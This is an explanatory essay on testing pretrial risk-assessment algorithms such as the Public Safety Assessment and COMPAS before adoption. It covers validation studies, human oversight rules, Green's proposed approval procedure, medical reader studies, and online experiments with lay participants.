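# Assessing how decision-makers will use an algorithm before an agency adopts it

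## Testing a risk score and testing the decisions people make with it

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use algorithms to estimate what a person is likely to do, such as miss a court date or commit another offence. The algorithm produces a risk score, a number or category that an official sees before deciding what happens to that person. The official usually makes the final decision, so a judge may release someone with a high score or detain someone with a low one. The score is therefore one part of a decision process that also includes how officials see the score, the local rules for using it, and the final decision.

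An agency considering a risk score can test the score alone or the whole process, including the decisions people make with the score. Tests of the score alone are common, partly because they require only past records, while tests of the whole process are harder and rarer. Researchers have studied both in some depth in US pretrial release, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person goes home or stays in jail until the case ends.

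### From a criminal record to a release decision

The most widely used pretrial tool in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and offers free. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that helps courts put the tool into practice. They looked for the facts that best predicted three outcomes among people released before trial: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. They chose nine factors, covering age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past missed court dates and past incarceration. The formula adds up points and is simple enough to work out by hand, but the rules of use require software to prevent mistakes.

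WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes the bail hearing of a 27-year-old man in Dane County, Wisconsin, in May 2018. He had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a physical fight with his fiancée. His PSA scores were 4 out of 6 for failure to appear and 3 out of 6 for a new arrest, with no flag for violence.

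The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) show how such a record leads to those scores. For example, someone aged 23 or over might have no convictions, one charge already pending at the time of arrest, and one missed court date in the past two years. On the failure-to-appear scale, the pending charge adds 1 point and the missed date adds 2, and the total of 3 converts to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, the pending charge adds 3 points and the missed date adds 1, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 3. If the current charge is violent, it adds 2 points on the violence scale and the pending charge adds 1, for a total of 3, which is one point short of the flag.

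Each jurisdiction writes its own grid to turn a pair of scores into a recommendation. Dane County's grid recommended releasing this man on a signature bond with no conditions, which meant that he would sign a promise to return and pay nothing up front. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same prediction leads to release with standard supervision, including a meeting and a phone call with staff every month. Local officials also write these grids without knowing much about their own defendants. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cautions that a jurisdiction cannot know how often people with each score succeed there until it has used the PSA and analysed the results. In the meantime, it can borrow figures from the places where researchers developed the tool.

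The hearing comes next. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, described how hearings ran in Dane County, partly from sitting next to the commissioner, the judicial officer who handles first appearances. Staff prepared and printed the scores each morning. The commissioner read the charges and the police affidavit, sometimes looked up the person's record, and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. The defence often brought up facts that the PSA leaves out, such as a job or family in the county. Each person's hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes and ended in a signature bond or a cash bond.

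In this man's case the prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA recommendation. Ordering cash would have been an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a morning hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, and he turned up later that day. One case cannot show that the PSA helped the commissioner make the right decision at the bail hearing, though it may have, as WisContext suggested. According to a county study that Greiner and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of arrestees between 2012 and 2016, before the PSA was introduced, received only a signature bond, so this commissioner might have ordered one anyway. Officials also use the printout differently. Few judges consulted it at later bail reviews. One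 who did gave little attention to the recommendation, and little to the violence flag because he did not know how the tool calculated it.

### Three questions about the same score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, separate three questions that people often run together:

- Does the score predict what it is supposed to predict?
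- Does it predict better than a judge who works without it?
- Do judges decide better when they have it?

They compare the sequence to the testing of a new drug. Checking whether a score predicts outcomes is like the earliest trials, which establish basic safety. Comparing the score with unaided judges is like the mid-sized trials that compare a drug with a placebo or current practice. Only studies of judges using the score are like the large final trials, which measure what happens to patients. An agency that adopts a tool because it predicts well is therefore relying on the equivalent of the earliest trials.

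A test of a risk score and a test of the decisions people make with it can give different results because judges and algorithms use different information. An algorithm uses recorded facts, such as age and prior convictions, and applies them the same way every time. A judge also has facts that no database holds; Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. But a judge may also react to things that predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour, or decide differently when tired. So a score can predict much better than chance and still do worse than a judge who notices unrecorded facts that help predict the outcome.

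Results on this comparison are mixed, so a finding that an algorithm outperforms judges applies to the particular algorithm and judges studied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent compared with judges' actual decisions. They also describe an analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges did on their own.

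A tool that clearly predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions. Judges may disregard it or follow it in the wrong cases. They also normally consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk when sentencing, so a more accurate forecast may not change the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found modest changes in decisions and no significant change in outcomes in Dane County.

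### What a validation study measures

A validation study tests only the score, measuring how well it predicts and whether its errors differ between groups. The PSA's own guidance, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), lists validation before use as best practice or, if a jurisdiction cannot do that, validation after one year of use. It also recommends measuring outcomes regularly once the tool is in use. It contains no recommendation to test, before adoption, how judges make decisions with the scores.

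Pennington County, South Dakota, began using the PSA in 2018. Native American people made up about half of the inmates in its jail and a tenth of the county's population, and one aim of the county's wider reforms was to reduce the number in jail. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, January 2025) reported how well the scores had predicted outcomes in cases from June 2018 to the end of 2021.

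Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later missed court (or was rearrested) had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

| Group | AUC, missed court date | AUC, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| White defendants | 0.64 | 0.65 |
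| Native American defendants | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Zottola and colleagues rate the tool's overall prediction of missed court dates as poor and its prediction of new arrests as fair. Both scores worked better for white than for Native American defendants, and the gap was large for missed court dates. Among white defendants, the share who came to court fell from 84 per cent at the lowest failure-to-appear score to 53 per cent at the highest, as it should if the score works. Among Native American defendants, it rose from 43 per cent to 60 per cent. Native American defendants also scored about a point higher on average. More than six years after the county began using the tool, Zottola and colleagues recommended that it stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions.

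This result is unusual, because at least a dozen earlier validations in other places had found that the PSA's scores predicted fairly well or better. The difference is a reason to test a tool locally rather than rely on its general record. Zottola and colleagues point out that record-keeping, local law and the services available to defendants can affect how well a score works.

The Pennington figures also call for caution. The county's system recorded only the first failure in each case, so it counted a person whom police rearrested before any missed hearing as having appeared. Because several of the same facts raise both scores, this may have made the failure-to-appear score look worse than it is. The report's summary also states that about two-thirds of people neither missed court nor faced a new arrest, which is hard to reconcile with its tables. There, 37 per cent of cases ended in a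 missed hearing, 37 per cent ended in a new arrest, and no case could count under both, which leaves about a quarter with neither.

Researchers also face a more general problem called selective labels. They see outcomes only for people whom officials released, so they cannot directly count errors about people who stayed in jail. Someone in jail cannot skip a hearing, and nobody learns whether that person would have skipped it if released. Zottola and colleagues started with 20,326 cases and could use 4,570. Most of the cases they dropped were still open or had ended early, but in 3,074 of them a judge had set bail or held the person without bail, and the data did not show who had paid.

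These results would not show whether the county's decisions improved, or how often judges overrode the recommendations, even if every AUC in the table were excellent. The study has no comparison group of hearings without the PSA, and it does not analyse overrides. Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county find out how often judges override the recommendations, for whom and why.

### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

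An invented example shows why accuracy leaves the matter unsettled. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with a correct yes-or-no answer. A judge working alone gets 300 wrong. The tool alone gets 250 wrong, so it is the better predictor. The judge's answer and the tool's differ in 250 cases, of which the tool is right in 150 and the judge in 100. (In another 150 cases both are wrong, and the tool cannot help.)

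Now suppose the judge sees the tool's answer before deciding, and changes a decision only where the two disagree. Among those disagreements, the judge switches to the tool's answer in x of the 150 cases where the tool is right and y of the 100 where it is wrong. The x switches remove one error each and the y switches add one each, so the total is 300 − x + y errors.

| How the judge responds | x (of 150) | y (of 100) | Errors |
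|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Always follows it | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Yields mostly when it is right | 100 | 20 | 220 |
| Yields mostly when it is wrong | 30 | 60 | 330 |

The judge and the tool together do better than either alone if the judge chooses well when to yield, but worse than the judge alone if the judge chooses badly, even though the tool is equally accurate in both cases. With the tool, the judge does better than when working alone whenever x is larger than y, and also does better than the tool only if x exceeds y by more than 50.

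Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong, can increase y. Blanket distrust is harmful because it keeps x small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance among judges so far, though their evidence covers only a few tools, mostly in US courts. Counting overrides does not show which problem a court has. A judge who yields in 120 of the 250 disagreements makes 220 errors if x is 100 and y is 20, but 300 errors if both are 60.

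The example simplifies real cases by treating all errors as equal. Jailing someone who would have come back to court and releasing someone who would not are different harms, and people weigh them differently. The example also assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every case, which selective labels rule out. Even with these complications, researchers have to watch people make decisions with the tool to learn x and y, because a validation study can estimate only how often the tool itself is wrong.

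### Impact assessments

To examine an algorithm in advance, reformers most often propose an impact assessment, in which an agency evaluates and documents the algorithm's likely effects before using it. People also use the term for evaluations of systems already in operation, according to *Examining the Black Box*, a guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body.

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental law. Since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and governments later extended the approach to privacy, data protection and human rights. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, compared their proposal for public agencies to an environmental impact assessment. They intended it to help communities and officials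 decide where, if anywhere, an algorithm is acceptable. Selbst writes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that such a system has to make the creator of an algorithm consider its possible social harms before implementation and leave documents that others can use later for accountability and policy.

Selbst also observes that the process depends on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. The creators of a tool like the PSA can supply its factors, point tables and validation results, but not x and y for judges in a county that has never used it. An assessment can therefore cover the software thoroughly and still contain no evidence about the decisions people make with it. The policy scholar Ben Green is among those who want agencies to gather that evidence before they adopt a tool.

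## Proposals to test the whole decision process before adoption

Many governments let agencies use algorithms in important decisions if a person reviews or makes the final decision in each case. This human oversight protects people only if the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared what such rules expect of people with research on what people do. He concluded that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it improves decisions and that oversight works.

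### What oversight rules expect of people

Green collected 41 policy documents and sorted them by the kind of oversight they emphasise. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws and 8 were official guidance. The other 10 concerned disputed US tools, either criminal justice risk scores or the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives child welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county a score for how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. He found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so his counts cover a selection of prominent rules.

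| What the documents call for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Human discretion | 14 | Arnold Ventures' assurance that judges need not follow the PSA |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government facial recognition |

Laws that limit solely automated decisions change little in courts or child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can technically comply by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Twelve of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but people have to know about that right and use it, and the decision may already have harmed them.

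Rules that emphasise discretion rely on officials to override the algorithm when it is wrong. Green cites evidence that officials often fail to do this. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges frequently depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing.

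None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely. Together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Judges can already disagree with the algorithm. The usual proposal for improving understanding is to provide explanations, but in experiments explanations have not helped people use predictions better, and some made people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias also persists after training.

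According to Green, the vast majority of this research shows that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Much of it comes from laboratory experiments and fields outside government. Green acknowledges a study in which Allegheny staff overrode many erroneous scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which a subset of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The evidence supports doubting oversight until someone has tested it, but does not show that oversight fails everywhere.

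Much of the evidence also concerns whether people correct the algorithm's mistakes, which is different from whether the algorithm helps them. The invented judge from earlier makes 300 errors alone. Suppose the judge yields in 100 of the 150 disagreements where the tool is right and in 70 of the 100 where it is wrong. The judge then overrides the tool 80 times, and 50 of those overrides are mistakes, but the judge's total errors fall to 270. Green wants agencies to show both that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions, so this tool could fail his test because the judge oversees it poorly, even though it improves the judge's decisions.

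### Who answers for a flawed tool

Green also argues that ineffective oversight rules make matters worse by reassuring the public about poor tools and moving the blame to front-line staff. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers, but responded to public concern by describing it as a "second opinion" that staff must review.

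Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that both could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they deployed a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

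Some regulators try to prevent empty oversight by expecting staff to disagree with the algorithm regularly. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that frequent overrides do not fix a bad algorithm, and that officials who distrust it that much should improve it or stop using it.

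These cases show how leaders can use an oversight rule to deflect criticism, but not how often this happens. Green does not estimate how many tools agencies would have rejected without such a rule.

### The reasoning in *State v. Loomis*

Green's most detailed example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores the risk of a new arrest within two years. Judges had to keep their discretion and could use the score to inform parts of a sentence but not to determine them. A list of concerns about COMPAS had to accompany the score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

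Green calls this circular. Judges have no reason to use a score if they may use it only when it does not change the sentence, and the score can improve sentences, as the court hoped, only by changing some of them. He adds that people often do not notice how much a score has influenced them, so judges cannot reliably limit its influence.

Whether the reasoning is circular depends on what "determine" means. A court can consistently forbid sentences based on a score alone and still let judges consider the score among other reasons. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* describes the ruling roughly this way, as a ban on using scores as the decisive factor. The contradiction appears when "determine" means "make any difference to the outcome", and the court's reason for upholding the sentence comes close to that. On either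 meaning, nobody can tell how much scores affect sentences unless they know what judges would have decided without them. A test comparing decisions with and without the score would show this.

### Green's procedure for adopting an algorithm

Green proposes that agencies complete a two-stage procedure before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. They would first justify the tool in a written report, then submit the report for public review and approval.

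The justification starts with red lines, which are uses that no test result could make acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. Critics argue that these violate basic rights, an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve.

If no red line applies, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Discretion matters most when officials must balance conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task at hand, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The outcome it predicts must also be something that people can measure reasonably well. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence. Green combines the two considerations in a table:

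| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, alone or mainly, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows benefits | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or mainly | People decide, alone or mainly, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows benefits |

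Pretrial release probably belongs in the right-hand column of Green's table, because judges balance several considerations. Under that table, judges in Pennington County, where the failure-to-appear score barely predicted missed court dates, would decide without the score. In a county where the PSA predicted well, judges would still decide without it unless research showed that it helped them.

That research would begin with laboratory experiments on lay people. Developers would use these to find where people misuse the algorithm and to try remedies, such as asking for a preliminary decision before showing the algorithm's advice. Developers and governments would then test the most effective designs on practitioners in a laboratory to estimate the likely effects of adoption. Green thinks an agency could skip the lay experiments, but he expects them to be useful because developers can recruit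 large samples of lay people quickly on online platforms.

A laboratory test could flatter the tool if participants have more time than judges do in hearings as short as Dane County's. Green raised the problem of time himself in comments reported in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), where he noted that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. (The example there was Google's Gmail.)

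The agency also has to plan how to monitor the tool after adoption, because officials can change how they use it. It might record overrides and check them for racial disparities, or examine whether staff feel less responsible for their decisions.

The report then goes to the public. For a city department, Green suggests a council vote, which some cities already require for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them. The two procedures give the public different amounts of power, because a council can reject the tool, whereas an agency normally makes the final decision itself after considering the comments, subject to court review.

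Green puts the burden of proof on the agency. His default assumption is that oversight will not work, so the agency may not use the tool if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. He adds that an agency that rejects a tool can still pursue other reforms to existing practice. He says the meaning of "improves" depends on the context of each decision, and gives accurate predictions and fair decisions as common standards.

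### Drug trials as a model

Green's procedure goes from the laboratory to adoption without a trial on real cases, a step that drug regulation includes. According to *Automating FDA Regulation* (2022), a 1962 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require proof that a drug is effective as well as safe, and phased clinical trials became the norm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi credit Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) with the comparison between drug trials and research on risk scores. They use it to organise existing studies, not to propose that a regulator approve each tool. Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021) goes further and calls for randomised controlled trials of new algorithms. It argues that trials would help show whether an AI bases its predictions on causes or mere correlations. But a trial that gives only some judges a score would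 show whether providing the score changes decisions and outcomes, which is what an agency needs to know, and not whether the predictions are based on causes.

The comparison with drug phases can also mislead an agency about when to stop testing. A drug that does no better than current practice in a mid-sized trial would not normally go on to a large one, but a risk score that predicts worse than judges can still help them. Suppose that, when the invented judge and a weaker tool disagree, the tool is right in 100 cases and wrong in 150. The tool alone would make 350 errors, compared with the judge's 300. If the judge defers to the tool in 60 of the 100 cases where it is right and only 20 of the 150 where it is wrong, the judge's errors fall to 260. An agency that required every tool to beat unaided judges before further testing would never discover this benefit. Green's table would allow such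 a tool only where the need for discretion is low.

### Requirements for the prediction and for its users

Other proposals put more weight on the tool itself or on discussion before anyone builds it. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, civil society groups and research laboratories, published ten requirements for criminal justice tools in April 2019. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* urged jurisdictions to address them before any further use. They fall into three groups:

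- **Accuracy, validity and bias.** Training data must measure the intended variables, developers must measure and reduce bias, and tools must not merge distinct predictions.
- **People who use the tool.** Predictions must be easy to interpret and come with confidence estimates, and users must attend training.
- **Governance.** Tools must reflect public policy goals, be open to outside research, and keep the data that people need to challenge a result. Jurisdictions must evaluate and monitor tools after deployment.

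None of these ten requires an agency to test how officials decide with a tool before adopting it. The second group assumes that clearer predictions and training will lead to reasonable decisions, and the research that Green cites gives reason to doubt this. A county could buy an interpretable tool and train every judge without learning whether the judges' decisions had improved. Still, one of the baselines the report suggests policymakers might choose would be useful for such a test: whether the tool improves on current processes and human decision-makers.

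The requirements were demanding even without a test of users. In VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI*, a news report on the publication, the Partnership's Alice Xiang said that no available tool met them. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) nevertheless endorsed the principles, although Arnold Ventures had developed the PSA and evidently did not withdraw it.

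*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on validity, meaning that a predictive algorithm predicts the quantity people think it does. The paper treats validity as one of three minimum conditions for justified use. The other two are value alignment, meaning that the system complies with the values of the people it affects, and reliability, meaning that its results stay consistent across users, occasions and conditions.

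Developers often have to predict a substitute for the outcome they care about. A court wants to know about new crimes, but its records contain arrests, which also depend on police decisions. Child welfare staff want to know whether a child will suffer harm, but their data show whether someone calls the hotline again. Coston and colleagues propose asking what the agency would want to learn from an oracle who knew the future, then comparing the answer with the outcomes in its records. They also propose asking whether each factor plausibly relates to the outcome and whether the people in the data resemble those the tool will score.

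These questions also matter when testing decisions, because the test can repeat the algorithm's mistake. If researchers score judges' decisions against later arrests, judges who follow an arrest-predicting tool may appear to improve even if they become no better at anticipating crime. Coston and colleagues ask agencies to state how the algorithm should complement existing information, though they do not call for tests of users. In their example, a child welfare agency expects its tool to flag reports that hotline staff would otherwise wrongly dismiss. Researchers could test that expectation by having staff review past reports with and without the tool.

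Coston and colleagues also criticise checklists for confirming that a team has completed every step before release, because such lists make deployment the default. They would ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. An independent board could review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects, though they warn that reviewers would bring their own biases. They say that answering questions about validity is not enough to justify using an algorithm.

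*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) starts even earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to develop or adopt a tool. The researchers worked with 32 people: 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 front-line decision-makers and 11 community advocates. They produced 132 questions, 52 of them about the tool's goals and intended use. One of the analysts worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement".

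A facilitator first chooses topics and invites the people who should discuss them. The group then works through selected questions in a workshop, and the facilitator writes up a recommendation with the main counterarguments and any remaining tasks. Finally, the agency publishes the report and invites comments. Kawakami and colleagues originally planned to require consensus before an agency could proceed, but participants thought this impractical and unnecessary.

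Some questions in the guidebook by Kawakami and colleagues are about the people who will use the tool, such as how front-line workers might respond to it and what evidence suggests that their training is adequate. An agency could run an experiment to answer these questions, but the suggested process does not require one. Staff in a workshop might still reveal, before the agency has spent much money, that they would ignore a score or that it addresses a problem they do not have. Two front-line workers suggested that staff meet separately before joining managers, to make candid answers more likely. The partner agencies were still planning pilots when the guidebook was published, so its effect on adoption decisions was unknown.

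### Medical software and its tests with users

The closest existing precedent for Green's tests is US medical device review. Some software marks suspicious areas on a medical image, such as a mammogram, and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician, much as a risk score leaves the decision to a judge. A 2020 FDA rule requires manufacturers of this kind of software to show that it improves the performance of the clinicians who read the images. Some other medical software reaches the market on tests of the software alone.

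Manufacturers can meet the rule with a reader study. Several clinicians interpret the same past images with and without the software, often in two sessions weeks apart so they are less likely to remember the cases. The researchers know which patients had the disease, for example from biopsies, so they can count how often the software turned a wrong reading into a right one and how often it did the reverse. A court would need to know the same quantities, x and y, about its judges.

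Usability tests can detect simpler failures. FDA guidance from 2016 recommended that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users carry out critical tasks under realistic conditions. Observers record mistakes and ask what caused them. A court could run a similar test cheaply by checking whether judges understand what each PSA score predicts and what the violence flag means.

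A reader study would be harder to run with judges than with radiologists because of selective labels, meaning that the outcome of release is known only for defendants who were released. Biopsies can establish whether a patient had cancer, whatever the clinician decided. A court test would have to use past cases that ended in release, and these would include too few of the people whom judges considered risky. A case file also leaves out much of a hearing, including the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner, while a set of images contains most of what a radiologist needs.

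Location also matters more for risk scores than for medical devices. A manufacturer sells the same device to many hospitals, but PSA grids differ between counties, so a good result in one county may not hold in another. Reader studies nevertheless show that a regulator can require developers to test people and software together before sale, at least when the correct answers are available.

### When people disagree about what counts as an improvement

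Release and sentencing decisions serve several aims, and no single number measures them all. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions without a tool, judges jail 100 people needlessly and release 100 who then miss court. With the tool, they jail 70 needlessly and release 120 who then miss court, so total errors fall from 200 to 190. But if one missed court date is as harmful as w needless detentions, total harm changes from 100 + 100w to 70 + 120w, and the tool is an improvement only if w is below 1.5.

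An experiment cannot determine w. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of a risk threshold as a question of values, and suggest that stricter and more lenient judges differ partly over which errors they would rather avoid. A council can still use a test to learn, for example, that the tool would spare 30 people needless detention but lead to 20 more missed court dates, and then decide whether that is worthwhile. The agency should commit to its measures before the test, because otherwise it could report whichever result looks best. Green's public review would be a natural place to debate the measures, although his procedure puts the tests before the review.

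The difficulty grows when officials cannot measure what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it in their bail study by using a jurisdiction where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges who sentence people also consider retribution, and no later event shows whether a punishment was deserved. Under Green's table, agencies must prove benefit in the high-discretion decisions where people are least likely to agree on what a benefit is. Because the burden is on the agency, persistent disagreement would usually prevent it from adopting the tool. A supporter of the tool could fairly reply that unaided judges never had to pass such a test.

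### When a good test result makes a bad tool harder to refuse

Some critics oppose a tool no matter how well people use it. For example, a coalition of 62 European civil society organisations asked the European Commission to set red lines for several uses of AI, including risk assessments in criminal justice. Green recognises that testing could weaken these critics' position. If an agency could show that its officials catch the algorithm's errors, critics would find it harder to argue that the agency should not use the algorithm at all.

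His procedure reduces this danger by setting red lines before the experiments and letting the public reject a tool that has passed them. But the agency that wants the tool also writes the report, and has already paid for the tests by the time the public sees it. Kawakami and colleagues observe that teams become more reluctant to explore alternatives once they have invested in an idea. An agency could hold the public debate about whether a use is acceptable before testing, then return for approval with the results.

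Refusing to test would not keep objectionable tools out of use either. By 2019 risk scores were already widely used in US criminal justice, and the Partnership on AI criticised their proponents for failing to adequately address even its minimum requirements beforehand.

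## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

Before an agency adopts a risk score, it can recruit members of the public online and watch how they use it. Participants read short descriptions of past cases, and researchers show the score to a randomly chosen group of participants. The researchers know how each case ended, so they can pay people for accurate predictions and measure whether the score helped. Green starts his testing plan with this kind of experiment, which cannot harm a real defendant.

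Green ran three of these experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. For the first, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they collected 13,850 predictions from 554 people in a week and paid them an average of $3.54 each. The payments totaled about $2,000, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time.

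### Predictions with and without the score

Green and Chen first built a risk score from the records of felony defendants in large US counties. It estimated the chance that someone released before trial would miss court or be rearrested, and its AUC of 0.67 was similar to that of tools in use. Because of selective labels, they included only defendants whom courts had released.

Each participant read 25 profiles. A profile gave the defendant's age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any past failure to appear, along with race and gender, which the score did not use. Participants then estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. For each answer they earned a reward of 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted chance and o is 1 if either event happened and 0 otherwise. People do best under this formula, called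 the Brier score, by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 30 per cent can expect a reward of 0.79 by saying so, and only 0.70 by answering 0 per cent.

People who saw the risk score earned an average of 0.786, compared with 0.756 for people who did not. Relying on the risk score alone would have earned 0.807. Of the people who saw the risk score, 24 per cent did better than it over their 25 cases and 64 per cent did worse.

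*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, describes a larger experiment that varied how people received the score. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people to predict the behaviour of defendants and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Some participants saw no score, and some saw only the number. Others found the score already filled in as their answer, made their own prediction before seeing it and then revised, read an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it, or learned the true outcome after each case.

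| | Average reward, bail | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, then true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30 per cent every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is a calculation from the samples, in which 32.3 per cent of defendants missed court or were rearrested and 26 per cent of borrowers defaulted. Someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30 per cent every time would have slightly outperformed the people who simply saw the score. The score may therefore have helped partly by moving guesses towards the overall rate, and less by helping people tell one defendant from another. An agency that runs this kind of test should include the same constant guess as a benchmark and check separately whether the score helps people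 rank cases by risk.

Explaining the score did not improve predictions over simply showing it.

### Why people rarely beat the score

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision.

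A court that must leave the decision to a judge should care most about how judges using the algorithm compare with judges alone. How much worse they do than the algorithm alone matters only where an agency could let the algorithm decide by itself.

Green and Chen's design also makes it very hard for people to beat the score. The loan profiles contained the same seven facts that the score used, and the bail profiles added only race and gender. Participants therefore had almost no extra information with which to correct the score, whereas judges hear facts that a score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that experiments simplify what judges normally see to give people and algorithms comparable tasks. These experiments can test whether a score helps people predict, but they provide little evidence about what a judge could add to it.

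Some participants barely respond to a score. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked lay people to predict reoffending in real cases and found that algorithmic advice changed about 7 per cent of predictions. Participants in *Disparate Interactions* moved on average about 60 per cent of the way from the unaided group's prediction to the score. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of predictions that changed and the second is how far the average prediction moved. Even so, an agency should not assume that people will respond to its tool as strongly as they did to another.

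### Feedback that judges do not get

Pooling participants' answers can change the result of an experiment. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave lay people short profiles of defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. The majority answer of a group of 20 people was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case. Green and Chen objected to many readers' conclusion that COMPAS was no better than untrained people, because the result depended on pooling many people's answers and COMPAS was more accurate than individuals. The comparison with individuals is closer to a bail hearing, where a defendant normally faces one judge.

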